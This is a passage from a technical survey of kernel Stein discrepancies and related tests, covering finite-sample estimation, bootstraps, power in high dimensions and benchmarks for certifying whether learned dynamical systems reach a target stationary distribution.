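A tester can instead add independent Gaussian noise to every recorded state and compare the result with a target blurred in the same way. With noise of standard deviation 3, the KSD for the reversed weights rises from 6 × 10⁻⁶ to about 0.07, which is large enough to detect the error with a few hundred samples. The tester needs the score of the blurred target, which has a formula for normal mixtures but usually has to be learned from reference states. Since noise also hides fine detail, the test should use several noise levels.

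Tempering flattens a density by raising it to a power β between 0 and 1, which multiplies its score by β. The tester can easily temper the target, but cannot temper the learned system's states to match because the tester has no formula for their density.

Noise makes the sample-side test better at comparing Q with μ, but it does not help rollouts reach their long-run distribution. It also does not fix the one-step dynamics-side test, because adding the same noise to the states before and after a step is equivalent to using a smoother kernel in the MMD, and no kernel makes the two-state robot's residual large. Running the system for more steps does make that residual large.

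### Moving the samples first

In 2023 Xing Liu, Andrew Duncan and Axel Gandy proposed moving the samples by a random step before computing the KSD. The step preserves the target, so samples that follow the target keep the same distribution. If the modes have the wrong weights, a suitable step turns that error into an error in shape, which the KSD can detect.

The target p has peaks at −5 and 5 with weights 0.2 and 0.8, and the samples have these weights reversed. Each step proposes moving every sample 9 units left or right with equal probability, and accepts a move from x to y with probability min(1, p(y)/p(x)). This rule preserves the target. Because too many samples start on the left, more of them move right than left. Those that move right land around 4 rather than 5 and distort the right-hand peak. After one step, the KSD with a Gaussian kernel is about 0.25.

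If the jumps were exactly 10 units long, the arrivals would have the same shape as the existing peak, and the KSD would still fail to detect the error. The tester must therefore know roughly where the modes are to choose the jump length.

This method also tests only the states in the rollouts. If a robot stays in one mode throughout a short rollout, the test correctly detects that the rollout does not match the target, but it does not show whether the robot would have visited the other mode later.

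### Why diffusion models can recover the weights

Diffusion models generate data by reversing a process that gradually adds noise, using a learned score at each noise level. They can produce modes in the right proportions even when the score of the clean data hardly depends on the mode weights. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*. At intermediate noise levels the modes overlap, so the scores there depend on the weights.

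They define a sensitivity index as the smallest ratio of the training loss to the squared error in the weight. The squared error is then at most the loss divided by the index. The index has the same role as the sum of the switching probabilities in the two-state chain, so a small loss is informative only if the index is not also small. They prove a lower bound on the index for normal mixtures in any dimension. They also consider estimators that use only noisy scores. Under their conditions, the best estimator using a suitable intermediate noise level has a worst-case squared error at most half that of any estimator using the clean score alone.

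The noise has to be large enough relative to the gap between the modes. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) proves that, for mixtures of linear regressions at any fixed noise level, the training signal for the weights vanishes as the components separate. Dennehy and colleagues similarly find that poorly chosen noise levels can reduce sensitivity and exaggerate some modes.

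OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, warn that blindness to mode weights can persist even when training averages over noise levels. They train models of the unnormalised density at each noise level. A diffusion sampler can get the mode weights from the high-noise stages, but a density model for clean data may still have the wrong weights when used alone. To correct this, they also train the model to identify which noise level produced a sample. The answer depends on ratios of densities at different noise levels, which change with the mode weights.

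A diffusion sampler also differs from a deployed policy in that it runs once through a fixed schedule, starting with enough noise to reach every mode. A policy or world model follows the same rule at every step and has no noisy phase to correct the weights of its modes. Dennehy and colleagues note that Langevin sampling, which uses only the clean score, may still produce the wrong weights. Their result can help a tester learn the scores of a blurred target for a sample-side test, but it does not bound the mixing rate of a learned system.

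### Does a KDS or SKDS tending to zero imply convergence?

Neither paper on learned diffusions proves that it does. The main theorems of Lorch and colleagues and Bleile and colleagues concern a discrepancy of exactly zero. Bleile and colleagues also prove an inequality for non-zero values, but it gives an upper limit on the SKDS:

√SKDS ≤ C(W + √W) + (a term for circulation)

Here W is a Wasserstein distance between the target and the model's stationary distribution, and C depends on the kernel, the drift and the noise. For a reversible model the circulation term is zero, so a nearly correct model has a small SKDS. A certificate would need an inequality in the other direction, one that bounds W in terms of the SKDS.

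The general claim is false, because a model can slow down or place most of its probability far from the target while its discrepancy tends to zero. Ruling out both failures does not make the claim true. In one example, the target is a standard normal distribution, and the model is the target's Langevin diffusion, with the noise coefficient fixed at √2, plus a narrow trap around 0 with steep but smooth sides. If the trap is 0.001 wide and multiplies the stationary density inside it by about 2,500, the model spends half its time there.

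Only about one reference state in 2,500 lies in the trap. With a Gaussian kernel of length 1, the KDS is about 0.00003, the same as for a model whose only error is a mean off by 0.012. If the trap is made narrower and deeper while still holding half the probability, both the KDS and the SKDS go to zero. The process does not mix slowly, since a one-dimensional diffusion soon reaches even a very narrow trap. The bound for classical discrepancies accounts for such traps through the Lipschitz constant M, which grows without limit as the sides of the trap become steeper.

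For some restricted families of models, the stationary distributions do converge to the target when the KDS tends to zero. This holds for the neural network models in both papers, whose drift is a bounded sigmoid network minus x, if the weights stay within fixed limits, the noise coefficients lie between two fixed positive values, and the target has a smooth, positive density and a finite variance. If the KDS tends to zero along a sequence of these models, some subsequence of their parameters converges to those of a model in the same family. The KDS varies continuously with the parameters, so it is zero for this limiting model, and the target is the model's only stationary distribution. The stationary distributions also vary continuously, because the term −x keeps their mass from escaping to infinity, so they converge to the target.

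This argument gives no rate, so it does not determine how small the KDS must be to guarantee a given accuracy. Wider limits on the weights allow narrower traps and rarer switching between modes, so the KDS must be smaller to rule out both.

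## What finite samples show in many dimensions

The theorems about exact zeros and small values describe averages over whole distributions. A tester has only n recorded states, so sampling error can hide a real discrepancy or produce a false one. Both effects depend strongly on the number of dimensions.

### Estimating the discrepancy

The earlier formula for KSD² is the V-statistic, which averages the Stein kernel k_μ over all n² pairs of recorded states. These include self-pairs, in which a state is paired with itself. Their terms are never negative, so the V-statistic is positive on average even when the samples come from the target. For samples from a standard normal target in d dimensions and a Gaussian kernel of length 1, its average is 2d/n. The U-statistic removes this bias by leaving out the self-pairs, as the KDS estimate does.

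*Minimax Estimation of Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (Gogolashvili, 2026) derives formulas for how much the self-pairs affect the estimate. With 500 exact draws from a 25-dimensional normal target, the V-statistic gives a KSD of about 0.32. The U-statistic, with negative values set to zero, gives an average of at most 0.0014. The true KSD is zero, so a tester who compares the V-statistic with a fixed threshold could reject a perfect system.

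The number of kernel evaluations for each estimate grows as n². Gorham and Mackey report that 50,000 samples in 51 dimensions took 400 seconds on 16 processor cores. With quadratic scaling, a million samples would take nearly two days.

For the SKDS, Bleile and colleagues use a linear-time estimate that splits the samples into n/2 separate pairs and averages over them. Like the U-statistic, it is unbiased, but it is much noisier. If the true discrepancy is zero, the linear-time estimate with a million samples is about as precise as the U-statistic with a thousand. Each requires about 500,000 kernel evaluations, so the linear-time estimate saves no computation for a given precision. It is useful mainly when samples are plentiful or when training uses a fresh batch at each step.

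### From a number to a test

The two groups that gave the KSD its closed formula in 2016 also turned it into a goodness-of-fit test. They were Qiang Liu, Jason Lee and Michael Jordan, and Kacper Chwialkowski, Heiko Strathmann and Arthur Gretton. The null hypothesis is that the samples come from exactly μ. If it is true and the samples are independent, n times the V-statistic has approximately the distribution of

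λ₁Z₁² + λ₂Z₂² + …

where the Zⱼ are independent standard normal variables and the weights λⱼ depend on the target and the kernel. These weights rarely have a formula, so both groups used a bootstrap, which approximates the distribution by repeatedly reweighting the data.

Chwialkowski's group used a wild bootstrap. It gives each state a random sign εᵢ, either +1 or −1, and computes

(1/n²) Σᵢⱼ εᵢεⱼ k_μ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

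The tester repeats this many times with new signs and rejects the null hypothesis if the original V-statistic exceeds 95 per cent of the results.

The method works because k_μ(x, y) is an inner product of two feature vectors, one for each state, that average to zero under the target. If the system is correct, multiplying the vectors by random signs does not change the typical size of their average. If it is incorrect, the vectors have a nonzero mean, which the signs cancel, so the resampled values tend to zero as n grows while the original value tends to the true KSD². The self-pairs contribute the same amount to the original and resampled values, because εᵢ² = 1, so their bias does not affect the decision.

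The same procedure works for the discrete-time dynamics-side test, where the feature of a reference state xᵢ and its successor yᵢ is k(yᵢ, ·) − k(xᵢ, ·). This feature averages to zero if μ is stationary.

Successive states of one rollout are usually correlated, which makes a bootstrap with independent signs invalid. Suppose each state is normal and has correlation 0.99 with the previous one. The mean of 10,000 such states is only about as precise as the mean of 50 independent draws. The bootstrap would set its rejection threshold as if all 10,000 states were independent, so it would usually reject a correct system.

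Chwialkowski et al. corrected for this by making the signs correlated too. At each step, the sign flips with probability a and otherwise stays the same. The signs are independent when a = ½, and smaller values give longer runs of equal signs, with average length 1/a. The runs should be long compared with the system's memory but short compared with the rollout. A tester can also keep only widely spaced states, or start many independent rollouts and keep one late state from each.

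The first two remedies require knowing roughly how long the memory lasts. Most 1,000-step rollouts of the slow two-state robot never leave their starting state. They contain no evidence that the memory lasts for thousands of steps, so the tester could not use them to choose *a* or the spacing.

### Why failing to reject is not a certificate

Gorham and Mackey repeated a test from the 2016 work, with 500 samples from a distribution whose mean was wrong by half a standard deviation in one coordinate. In 25 dimensions, the test with a Gaussian kernel rejected the null hypothesis only 2 per cent of the time. With fewer samples, it would be even less likely to detect the error. But with enough samples, it would reject almost any learned system, because the system's distribution will never match the target exactly.

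A certificate requires the opposite null hypothesis, that the KSD is at least some tolerance ε. The tester certifies the system only if the data would be improbable under every distribution with a KSD that large. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. The tester can do this by computing an upper confidence bound for the KSD and checking that it is below ε.

Such a bound is available if k_μ(x, x) is at most B² at every state the system can visit. For n independent states, a standard concentration inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

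KSD ≤ KSD_V + B(1 + √(2 log(1/δ)))/√n

where KSD_V is the square root of the V-statistic. Take a five-dimensional standard normal target and a Gaussian kernel of length 1, and suppose physical limits keep the system within 5 units of the origin. Then k_μ(x, x) = ‖x‖² + 5, so B² = 30. Certifying a KSD below 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence takes about five million independent states, even if the system is nearly perfect. A KSD of 0.01 is what an error of 0.04 in the mean would produce.

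When no physical limits bound the system's states, the Stein kernel is usually unbounded, because the score grows with distance. Cribeiro-Ramallo, Aich and colleagues (2025), in *The Minimax Lower Bound of Kernel Stein Discrepancy Estimation*, note that boundedness "practically never holds" for KSDs. A tester must then assume something about the distribution of the learned system's states.

Gogolashvili's results provide a possible starting point. If θ is the true KSD and v is the average of k_μ(X, X′)² over independent pairs from the system, the U-statistic has variance at most

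4θ²√v/n + 2v/(n(n − 1))

Chebyshev's inequality turns this into a confidence bound once the tester has an upper limit on v. Gogolashvili gives such a limit when the system's density never exceeds L times the target's. With L = 2 in the five-dimensional example, the tester can certify a KSD below 0.05 from about 38,000 independent states.

However, that condition already implies that an accident with a target probability of 0.1 per cent has a true probability of at most 0.2 per cent. For many purposes this bound is more useful than the conclusion about the KSD, and the tester has had to assume it. Estimating v from the rollouts does not remove the need for this assumption, since a few runaway states that never appeared in them could make v much larger than the estimate.

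### When the discrepancy was also the training loss

Training selects parameters that give a low discrepancy on the training samples, partly because of sampling error, so the discrepancy measured on those samples tends to be too low. This error can grow without bound for the linear-time SKDS estimate, which contains the term 4b(x)·b(x′)k(x, x′) for each pair of reference states. If the pairs are fixed and the drift b is flexible enough, training can make the drifts at the two states of each pair point in opposite directions and grow without limit. The estimate then tends to minus infinity, although the true SKDS cannot be negative. Bleile and colleagues draw random batches during training, which prevents this extreme case but not ordinary overfitting.

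The tester therefore needs samples that were not used in training, which means new reference states for the KDS or SKDS and new rollouts for the KSD. Using held-out data to choose among models also weakens the guarantee. If the tester compares 20 models on the same held-out set and certifies the best, each bound should have an error probability of δ/20 to keep the overall error probability at most δ.

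Huang and Niu (2025), in *Computationally efficient goodness-of-fit tests through kernelized Stein discrepancy*, find that without a separate test set, a wild bootstrap that ignores the fitting step can reject correct models too often. Their correction adjusts each state's feature vector for that state's influence on the fitted parameters, and needs only one fit. The correction requires the fitted parameters to behave, for large samples, like an average of independent contributions from the data. Many classical estimators have this property, but training a large neural network by stochastic gradient descent does not guarantee it.

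Their null hypothesis also differs from the one a certifier needs. It is that some member of the model family matches the data, whereas the certifier has to assess one particular fitted member. They find that the adjusted test cannot detect certain small departures from the family. With held-out data, the fitted model is fixed, so the ordinary test applies.

### Power and dimension

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a wrong distribution. In Gorham and Mackey's experiment, the target is a standard normal distribution, and each sample is a normal draw with a random number between 0 and 1 added to its first coordinate. They averaged over 400 simulations with 500 samples each and included a normality test by Baringhaus and Henze for comparison.

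The last column of the table gives the true KSD² divided by the standard deviation that the U-statistic would have for samples from the target. It uses Gogolashvili's formulas for a Gaussian kernel with length scale 1.

| Dimension | Power, Gaussian KSD | Power, IMQ KSD | Power, Baringhaus–Henze | Signal divided by noise, Gaussian KSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 27 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9 |
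| 10 | 0.88 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 15 | 0.29 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.3 |
| 25 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.1 |

For the IMQ kernel, the same ratio is about 18 in 25 dimensions. It falls only as 1/√d, so it would stay above 2 until about 2,000 dimensions.

The IMQ kernel does so well here partly because Gorham and Mackey changed the mean, and in 25 dimensions the test with this kernel is largely a test of the mean. Most pairs of draws from the target are about 7 units apart, so the kernel is close to 0.14 for nearly every pair. The main term of the Stein kernel is then about 0.14 x·y, and its average over pairs is about 0.14 times the squared length of the sample mean.

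Singhal, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Kernelized Complete Conditional Stein Discrepancies*, tested an error that leaves the mean and covariance unchanged. The target was again standard normal, but each coordinate of the samples followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. With 1,000 samples, the power of the KSD test fell substantially as the dimension grew, even though they set the Gaussian kernel's length scale to the median distance between samples, a common remedy in high dimensions. They report similar results for the IMQ kernel. With that kernel, 500 samples and 25 dimensions, the signal is only about half the noise, whereas for the shifted mean it is 18 times the noise.

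Aaditya Ramdas and co-authors argued that comparisons across dimensions need "fair" alternatives, in which the underlying difference, measured by quantities such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, stays the same as the dimension grows. They found that the power of kernel tests against such alternatives falls with dimension, even with the median rule. Gorham and Mackey's alternative is fair in this sense because it changes only one coordinate, whatever the dimension. The Laplace alternative becomes easier for an ideal test to detect as the dimension grows, because each new coordinate adds evidence. In 25 dimensions, a test designed for Laplace errors would need only a handful of samples.

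The IMQ results are therefore good evidence about errors in the mean, but not about errors in the tails or in the relationships between variables. Before relying on a pass, a tester should build systems with the kinds of faults that matter and measure how often the test rejects them.

High dimension can also cause false alarms. Fisher and Oates (2022), in *Gradient-Free Kernel Stein Discrepancy*, replace the target's score with that of a simpler density q and weight each state by q(x)/p(x), where p is the target density. They found that in high dimensions the discrepancy began to fall only once the samples were extremely close to the target.

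The weights may explain this. Suppose the target is standard normal and q is normal with 1.5 times the variance in every direction. The weights average 1 under the target, but their mean square in d dimensions is about 1.155ᵈ. This is 18 in 20 dimensions and 1.8 million in 100, so a few states dominate the estimate. Fisher and Oates also prove that their discrepancy does not always control convergence. With an IMQ kernel, it does if q satisfies Gorham and Mackey's conditions and the ratio q/p never falls below some positive constant.

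### Estimating a discrepancy and detecting a difference

Cribeiro-Ramallo, Aich and colleagues prove a minimax lower bound for the KSD, showing that no estimator's worst-case error can shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. Their proof compares a standard normal distribution with one whose mean is shifted by 1/√n. No method can reliably tell n samples of one from n samples of the other, but their KSDs differ by a constant times 1/√n. Any estimator must therefore make an error of about that size on at least one of them. The V-statistic achieves this rate if the feature vectors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

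*Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó, 2026) extends the result to the MMD on very general spaces. With n samples from one distribution and m from the other, the best worst-case estimation error is of order 1/√n + 1/√m, so collecting more rollouts cannot compensate for a small set of reference states.

For the kernel exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), the constant in the 2025 paper's lower bound is (4γ + 1)^(−d/4)/2, which shrinks as the dimension d grows. For a kernel of length 1, it falls from 0.29 in two dimensions to 0.0005 in 25. The lower bound therefore allows smaller errors in higher dimensions, although the paper concludes that estimation may become exponentially harder.

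Gogolashvili fixes the target and finds the smallest possible error in estimating the KSD, up to a constant factor. This error is proportional to √(h/n), where h² is the average of k_μ(X, X′)² over independent draws X and X′ from the target. The U-statistic achieves it, but the V-statistic does not. With a Gaussian kernel of fixed length scale, h falls exponentially with dimension, so estimating the KSD to a given absolute accuracy takes fewer samples in higher dimensions.

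A faulty system still becomes harder to detect as the dimension grows, because the KSD of a given fault falls even faster. In d dimensions, with a kernel of length scale 1, shifting the mean by δ gives a KSD of 3^(−d/4)δ. For a shift of 0.5 to produce a signal twice the noise, the tester needs about 36 samples in 2 dimensions, 7,400 in 25 and 1.7 billion in 100.

Scaling the kernel's length with √d removes the exponential growth. Gogolashvili shows that the best estimation error is then proportional to d^(1/4)/√n, and the signal from a shifted mean no longer vanishes. But a kernel this wide is again nearly constant across pairs, so it has the same difficulty with Laplace errors.

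Omar Hagrass, Bharath Sriperumbudur and Krishnakumar Balasubramanian studied how large a difference between two distributions must be for a test to detect it. They measured the difference by the χ² divergence, the average squared deviation of the density ratio from 1. Gogolashvili reports that they proved ordinary KSD tests can require a larger difference than the best possible test. The KSD² is a sum of terms λⱼaⱼ², where aⱼ is the size of the difference in direction j and λⱼ is that direction's weight from the null distribution above. A large difference in a direction with a tiny weight therefore barely affects the total. Hagrass and co-authors made the weights more even, which gave tests that achieve the best possible rate. Their result concerns detection and does not provide an upper bound on the discrepancy.

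### The d⁸ condition

For models that are linear in their parameters, Bleile and colleagues prove that the exact SKDS is a convex function of those parameters, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Sampling error can make the estimate non-convex, but they prove that, with enough samples, adding a small penalty on the size of the parameters restores convexity with high probability. The constants in their bound grow as d⁷, and they state that the number of samples must grow as d⁸.

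In 20 dimensions, d⁸ is 25.6 billion, which must still be multiplied by an unknown constant. A robot that records 100 states per second would need about eight years to collect 25.6 billion states. The theorem also requires independent samples, and successive states would not be independent. Doubling the dimension to 40 would multiply the number by 256. Bleile and colleagues used 1,000 samples per data set in their 20-dimensional experiments.

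This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, because the proof uses worst-case bounds. Training may work well with far fewer samples, but the guarantee does not cover training at the scale of those experiments. Even with enough samples, it would concern only the shape of the training objective. The lowest achievable SKDS could still be large, or the model's stationary distribution far from the target.

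### Faster and more sensitive variants

A method that searches fewer test functions, or searches them imperfectly, underestimates the discrepancy. That is often acceptable when testing for faults, because a violation too large to be explained by sampling error is still real. But a certificate needs an upper bound on the discrepancy, and most of the faster or more sensitive variants do not provide one.

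The Nyström method selects m of the n states at random and uses only test functions built from the Stein kernel at those states. According to Cribeiro-Ramallo, Aich and colleagues, it takes roughly mn + m³ operations. For a million states and m = 1,000, this is about two billion, compared with a trillion for all pairs. The method keeps the 1/√n rate if the feature vectors have light tails, the weights λⱼ fall quickly enough and m is large enough. But it projects the average feature vector onto a smaller space, so its value can never exceed the V-statistic. It would be suitable for certification only with a separate bound on the projection error.

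Random-feature discrepancies, which Jonathan Huggins and Lester Mackey proposed in 2018, replace the full search with a set of randomly chosen functions. Wittawat Jitkrittum and co-authors' finite-set Stein discrepancy evaluates the best test function at a few locations, which can be chosen using part of the data. Both take time proportional to n. In Singhal and colleagues' Laplace experiment, both lost power as the dimension grew, even when the locations were optimised. A small value from either may only mean that the chosen functions or locations missed the fault.

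Sliced discrepancies project the states onto one-dimensional lines, where kernels work better, and look for the line with the largest difference. Singhal and colleagues point out that the test's power depends on how well the optimiser finds this line, which is hard to guarantee. Neural networks can also serve as test functions. A trained network may find a fault that a fixed kernel misses, but if it finds none, the training may have failed. Both methods need separate data for the final evaluation, because the search fits the sampling error in the data it uses.

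Singhal and colleagues instead compare the distribution of each coordinate given all the others. In the Laplace experiment, their test's power stayed at 1 as the dimension increased. The method needs new draws of each coordinate from the learned system's conditional distribution. When these are unavailable, they train a neural network to generate them. Their error bound requires this network to be accurate for every value of the other coordinates, but a validation set measures only its average accuracy.

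A discrepancy modified in these ways can also lose convergence control. Fisher and Oates list newer discrepancies, including sliced and conditional versions, and note that only some of them have been proved to control convergence. A variant with more power against one type of error can therefore provide weaker assurance against others.

### When the score is an estimate

Most KSD theory assumes that the tester knows the target's score exactly. Gogolashvili leaves the effect of an estimated score open, but it has a simple bound. If the estimated score is wrong by e(x) at state x, the Stein operator changes by e(x)·g(x). For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, every allowed vector field g has length at most 1, so the KSD changes by at most E‖e(X)‖, where X is a state of the learned system.

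Extra rollouts do not reduce the error from estimating the target. Suppose the target is a 25-dimensional normal distribution with known covariance, and the tester estimates its mean from 1,000 reference states. The estimated mean is typically off by about 0.16. With an IMQ kernel, a perfect system then has an apparent KSD of about 0.06, however many rollouts the tester collects. The KSD² is almost twice the noise with 500 rollout states and 18 times the noise with 5,000, at which point the test would almost certainly reject the perfect system.

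The bound also depends on the states the learned system visits, but score estimates are most accurate where reference states are common. A faulty system may visit regions with no reference states, where the estimated score depends on how the network extrapolates. If the network's output is bounded, so is its score, and the IMQ kernel no longer controls convergence. A score learned from reference data can therefore remove the protection against distant states that the kernel was chosen to provide.

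The MMD between reference states and rollouts does not need the score, and the sampling error of the reference states enters its calculation explicitly. The dynamics-side tests do not need the score either, and their reference states are often closer to independent than the states of a rollout. In many dimensions, however, their kernels can miss the same kinds of error.

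## Simulation experiments on samplers and learned diffusions

Approximate Markov chain samplers are a useful test case for a Stein discrepancy because the tester knows the target's score exactly and the sampler often has the wrong stationary distribution. Statisticians use these samplers to draw from a posterior distribution, which describes the plausible values of a model's parameters given some data. An approximate sampler uses only part of the data at each step, whereas an exact sampler uses all of it. The approximate sampler therefore takes more steps in the same time but converges to a distribution slightly different from the posterior.

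### Choosing between biased samplers

Gorham and Mackey studied the approximate slice sampler of DuBois and co-authors, in which a tolerance ε controls how much of the data each step uses. The sampler is exact at ε = 0 and becomes faster and more biased as ε grows. They targeted a posterior with two modes and, for each tolerance, ran 50 independent chains, each limited to 148,000 likelihood evaluations. They compared two measures of quality, the median KSD with an IMQ kernel and the median effective sample size. Effective sample size estimates how many independent draws would give averages as precise as the chain's, so it reflects random error but not bias.

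Effective sample size was highest at ε = 0.1, the largest tolerance tested, but the samples there were far too spread out. The KSD was lowest at ε = 0.01, where the samples most closely resembled the target. At ε = 0, the budget allowed so few steps that the chain barely covered the second mode.

The KSD therefore detected a bias that the standard measure missed. But it was also lower for a sampler with the wrong stationary distribution than for the exact sampler. That ranking suits a statistician with a fixed budget, who cares about the sample's total error, but it is wrong for certifying long-run behaviour, because only the exact chain would eventually reach the target. A KSD computed from a finite run combines error in the stationary distribution with error from stopping early.

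Gorham and Mackey's second experiment compared two versions of stochastic gradient Fisher scoring, a sampler by Ahn and co-authors. The target was the posterior of a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten sevens from nines, based on 10,000 images. Neither version has this target as its stationary distribution. The full version inverts a 51 × 51 matrix at each step, and the other saves computation by inverting only a diagonal matrix. Gorham and Mackey discarded the first half of each sampler's run, which left 50,000 states per sampler.

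The KSD was lower for the full version. A check against 100,000 steps of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower but more trustworthy sampler, also favoured the full version on the means and 95 per cent confidence regions for pairs of coefficients. The faster version saved only about 10 per cent of the time per sample, 0.0017 seconds against 0.0019, and lost much more in accuracy.

This is good evidence that a KSD can rank two samplers correctly in 51 dimensions without a reference run. However, it is a single comparison, and a ranking does not show whether the better sampler is good enough. Computing the KSD for all 50,000 states also took longer than either sampler needed to produce them. In another experiment, the graph Stein discrepancy, the alternative with an explicit error bound, took about as long as the KSD in one dimension and 10 to 1,000 times as long in four.

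Gorham and Mackey also ran an experiment that resembles training, because it minimises the KSD directly. They took 100 exact draws from a standard normal distribution and reweighted them to minimise the KSD. They then measured the error in the weighted mean, averaged over 500 repetitions. The IMQ kernel gave more accurate means than a Gaussian kernel. The error that remains after minimising a discrepancy therefore depends on the kernel, even for this simple target.

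### Benchmarks for learned diffusions

Lorch and colleagues trained diffusions to predict the effects of interventions. An intervention changes the equation for one variable, for example by adding a constant to its drift, and this can shift the stationary distribution of every other variable. The training data are unordered samples from the stationary distributions before and after various interventions. The model has to predict the stationary distribution after an intervention on a variable that no training intervention targeted.

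Their simulated systems had 20 variables and came from three sources:

- linear SDEs with feedback loops
- linear structural causal models with feedback loops, in which each variable equals a weighted sum of other variables plus noise
- SERGIO, a nonlinear simulator of gene expression, which they ran without feedback loops.

The benchmark used 50 randomly generated systems from each source. Each system had one undisturbed data set, 10 training interventions and 10 test interventions, with 1,000 samples per data set. A second run of the whole benchmark used a different pattern of links, in which a few variables have many connections.

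They fitted a linear drift and a neural drift with eight hidden units per variable. For each test intervention, they adjusted the added constant until the model's mean for the disturbed variable matched the test data. They then simulated 1,000 states from the model and computed the Wasserstein-2 distance between these states and the true samples. Unlike the ordinary Wasserstein distance, this one averages squared distances and then takes the square root.

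The five competing methods all fit structural causal models. GIES and IGSP assume linear effects without feedback, and DCDI allows nonlinear effects but no feedback. LLC allows feedback with linear effects, and NODAGS allows it with nonlinear effects. In the main benchmark, both KDS models had significantly lower Wasserstein distances than all five competitors on all three data sources. With the other pattern of links, the linear KDS model did so again, but the neural one was not significantly better than GIES on one source. The KDS models' advantage was less consistent for errors in the mean, particularly against DCDI and NODAGS on gene data.

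GIES did well on the linear systems even though it assumes there are no feedback loops. A method can therefore predict these distributions fairly accurately with a wrong model of the dynamics, so a good score is only weak evidence that the learned dynamics are right.

The Wasserstein distances are also more useful for ranking than as absolute errors, because even a perfect model would not score zero. Two samples of 1,000 states from the same 20-dimensional standard normal distribution are more than 3 apart on this measure, since few points in one sample have a close neighbour in the other.

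### The faster discrepancy

Bleile and colleagues repeated the benchmark with the SKDS and added the two KDS models as competitors. They looked for improvements of at least 5 per cent. The linear SKDS model beat most of the causal methods and performed about as well as KDS. On the gene data, the neural SKDS model was among the best.

The neural SKDS model performed worse than the KDS models on one data source, linear SDEs with links placed independently at random, where its Wasserstein distances were significantly higher. Bleile and colleagues suggest that the cause may be poorly tuned settings or the difficulty of fitting a flexible model to linear data. The SKDS's penalty on circulation, which feedback loops often produce, may also contribute. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the linear SKDS model had the same penalty and did not perform significantly worse.

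The significance tests probably overstate the certainty of these differences. Each test used 500 pairs of scores, from 10 interventions in each of 50 systems. The tests assume the scores are independent, but the 10 from one system are not, because they share a fitted model.

The saving in time is clearer. Bleile and colleagues timed one training step, which consists of computing the discrepancy and its derivatives for 1,000 samples in 20 dimensions. The table gives the average time in milliseconds over 50 repetitions.

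| Kernel | KDS | SKDS |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 117 | 22 |
| Gaussian with less weight on distant states | 183 | 30 |
| IMQ⁺ with less weight on distant states | 293 | 46 |

The guarantees about moments for the IMQ⁺ kernel of Kanagawa and colleagues do not automatically carry over to the last kernel, because IMQ⁺ multiplies by weights that grow with distance from the origin, while the last kernel divides by them.

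With a Gaussian kernel, 20,000 such steps would take 39 minutes with KDS and about 7 with SKDS. The difference matters for training, but a certifier evaluates a finished model only a few times, so SKDS would save only a fraction of a second. That would not justify using SKDS, because it also rejects correct models with circulation.

### What the benchmarks measure

A model can have a KDS of exactly zero and still fail the benchmark. Take the rotating model with drift −x + ωJx, which preserves the standard normal distribution in the plane at every rotation speed ω. If an intervention adds a constant δ to the first variable's drift, the long-run mean moves to

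(δ, ωδ)/(1 + ω²)

With ω = 0 the second variable does not respond, and with ω = 1 it moves as much as the first. A tester cannot distinguish these models using samples from the undisturbed system. A poor prediction for a new intervention is therefore not a false acceptance, because the model may still fit the data used to compute the discrepancy. The tester also cannot compute the KDS for the new intervention in advance, because that would require reference states from the disturbed system.

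Certification depends more on how often a model with a small discrepancy has the wrong stationary distribution. The published comparisons do not show this, since they report each training method's accuracy, mostly as medians and quartiles over many interventions. If one fitted model in 20 diverged, the median would hardly change.

Lorch and colleagues warn that learned models may be unstable or diverge in simulation "despite a decreasing or near-zero KDS loss". They attribute this to training having slowed the model down. They also found that without a penalty on links between variables, training could produce linear models that were barely stable. They report that the stationary distribution can also collapse onto a small part of the data, which may mean that the kernel's length scale is too small.

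A one-variable example shows how a nearly zero KDS can accompany instability. Let the target be the standard normal distribution and the model be

dXₜ = 0.01Xₜ dt + 0.01 dWₜ

The drift pushes the state away from zero, so the model has no stationary distribution. Over 1,000 units of time, any distance from zero grows by a factor of about 22,000. But the state moves slowly at first, and with a Gaussian kernel of length 1 the KDS is only 0.00002.

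The usual remedy, fixing each variable's effect on itself at −1, excludes this model but not every model like it. The two-variable drift matrix discussed earlier had off-diagonal entries of 0.999, and the sum of the variables decayed at a rate of 0.001. If those entries rise to 1.001, the sum grows at a rate of 0.001 instead.

Lorch and colleagues chose their final kernel length and penalty by simulating candidate models and picking the settings with the lowest Wasserstein distance on a held-out intervention. They needed a measure other than the KDS because KDS values computed with different kernels are not directly comparable. The good results therefore come from combining KDS training with simulation, and they do not show that the KDS alone would have identified the good models.

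Simulation also has limits. Lorch and colleagues used steps of 0.01 time units and kept every 500th state, so 1,000 states covered about 5,000 units. That is long enough to expose most models that diverge or drift to the wrong mean. But if a model jumps to a bad region once in 100,000 units on average, a 5,000-unit run has only about a 5 per cent chance of containing a jump.

The theorems do not fill this gap because the drifts in both benchmarks violate the boundedness assumption. A discrepancy of exactly zero would still establish stationarity for these models, but training never reaches zero.

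### Recovering dynamics from unordered samples

*A Fokker-Planck-Based Loss Function that Bridges Dynamics with Density Estimation* (Lu, Kuśmierz and Mihalas, 2025) approaches the same problem through the Fokker-Planck equation, which governs how a density changes over time. The November 2025 revision names the method DyNoSeD and adds a way to fit the dynamics with a KSD. Both approaches start from samples without time stamps.

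In the original method, the model has drift b and noise coefficient √(2D), and s is the score of the data's distribution. If that distribution is stationary, the following residual is zero at every state:

ρ(x) = b(x)·s(x) + ∇·b(x) − D(‖s(x)‖² + ∇·s(x))

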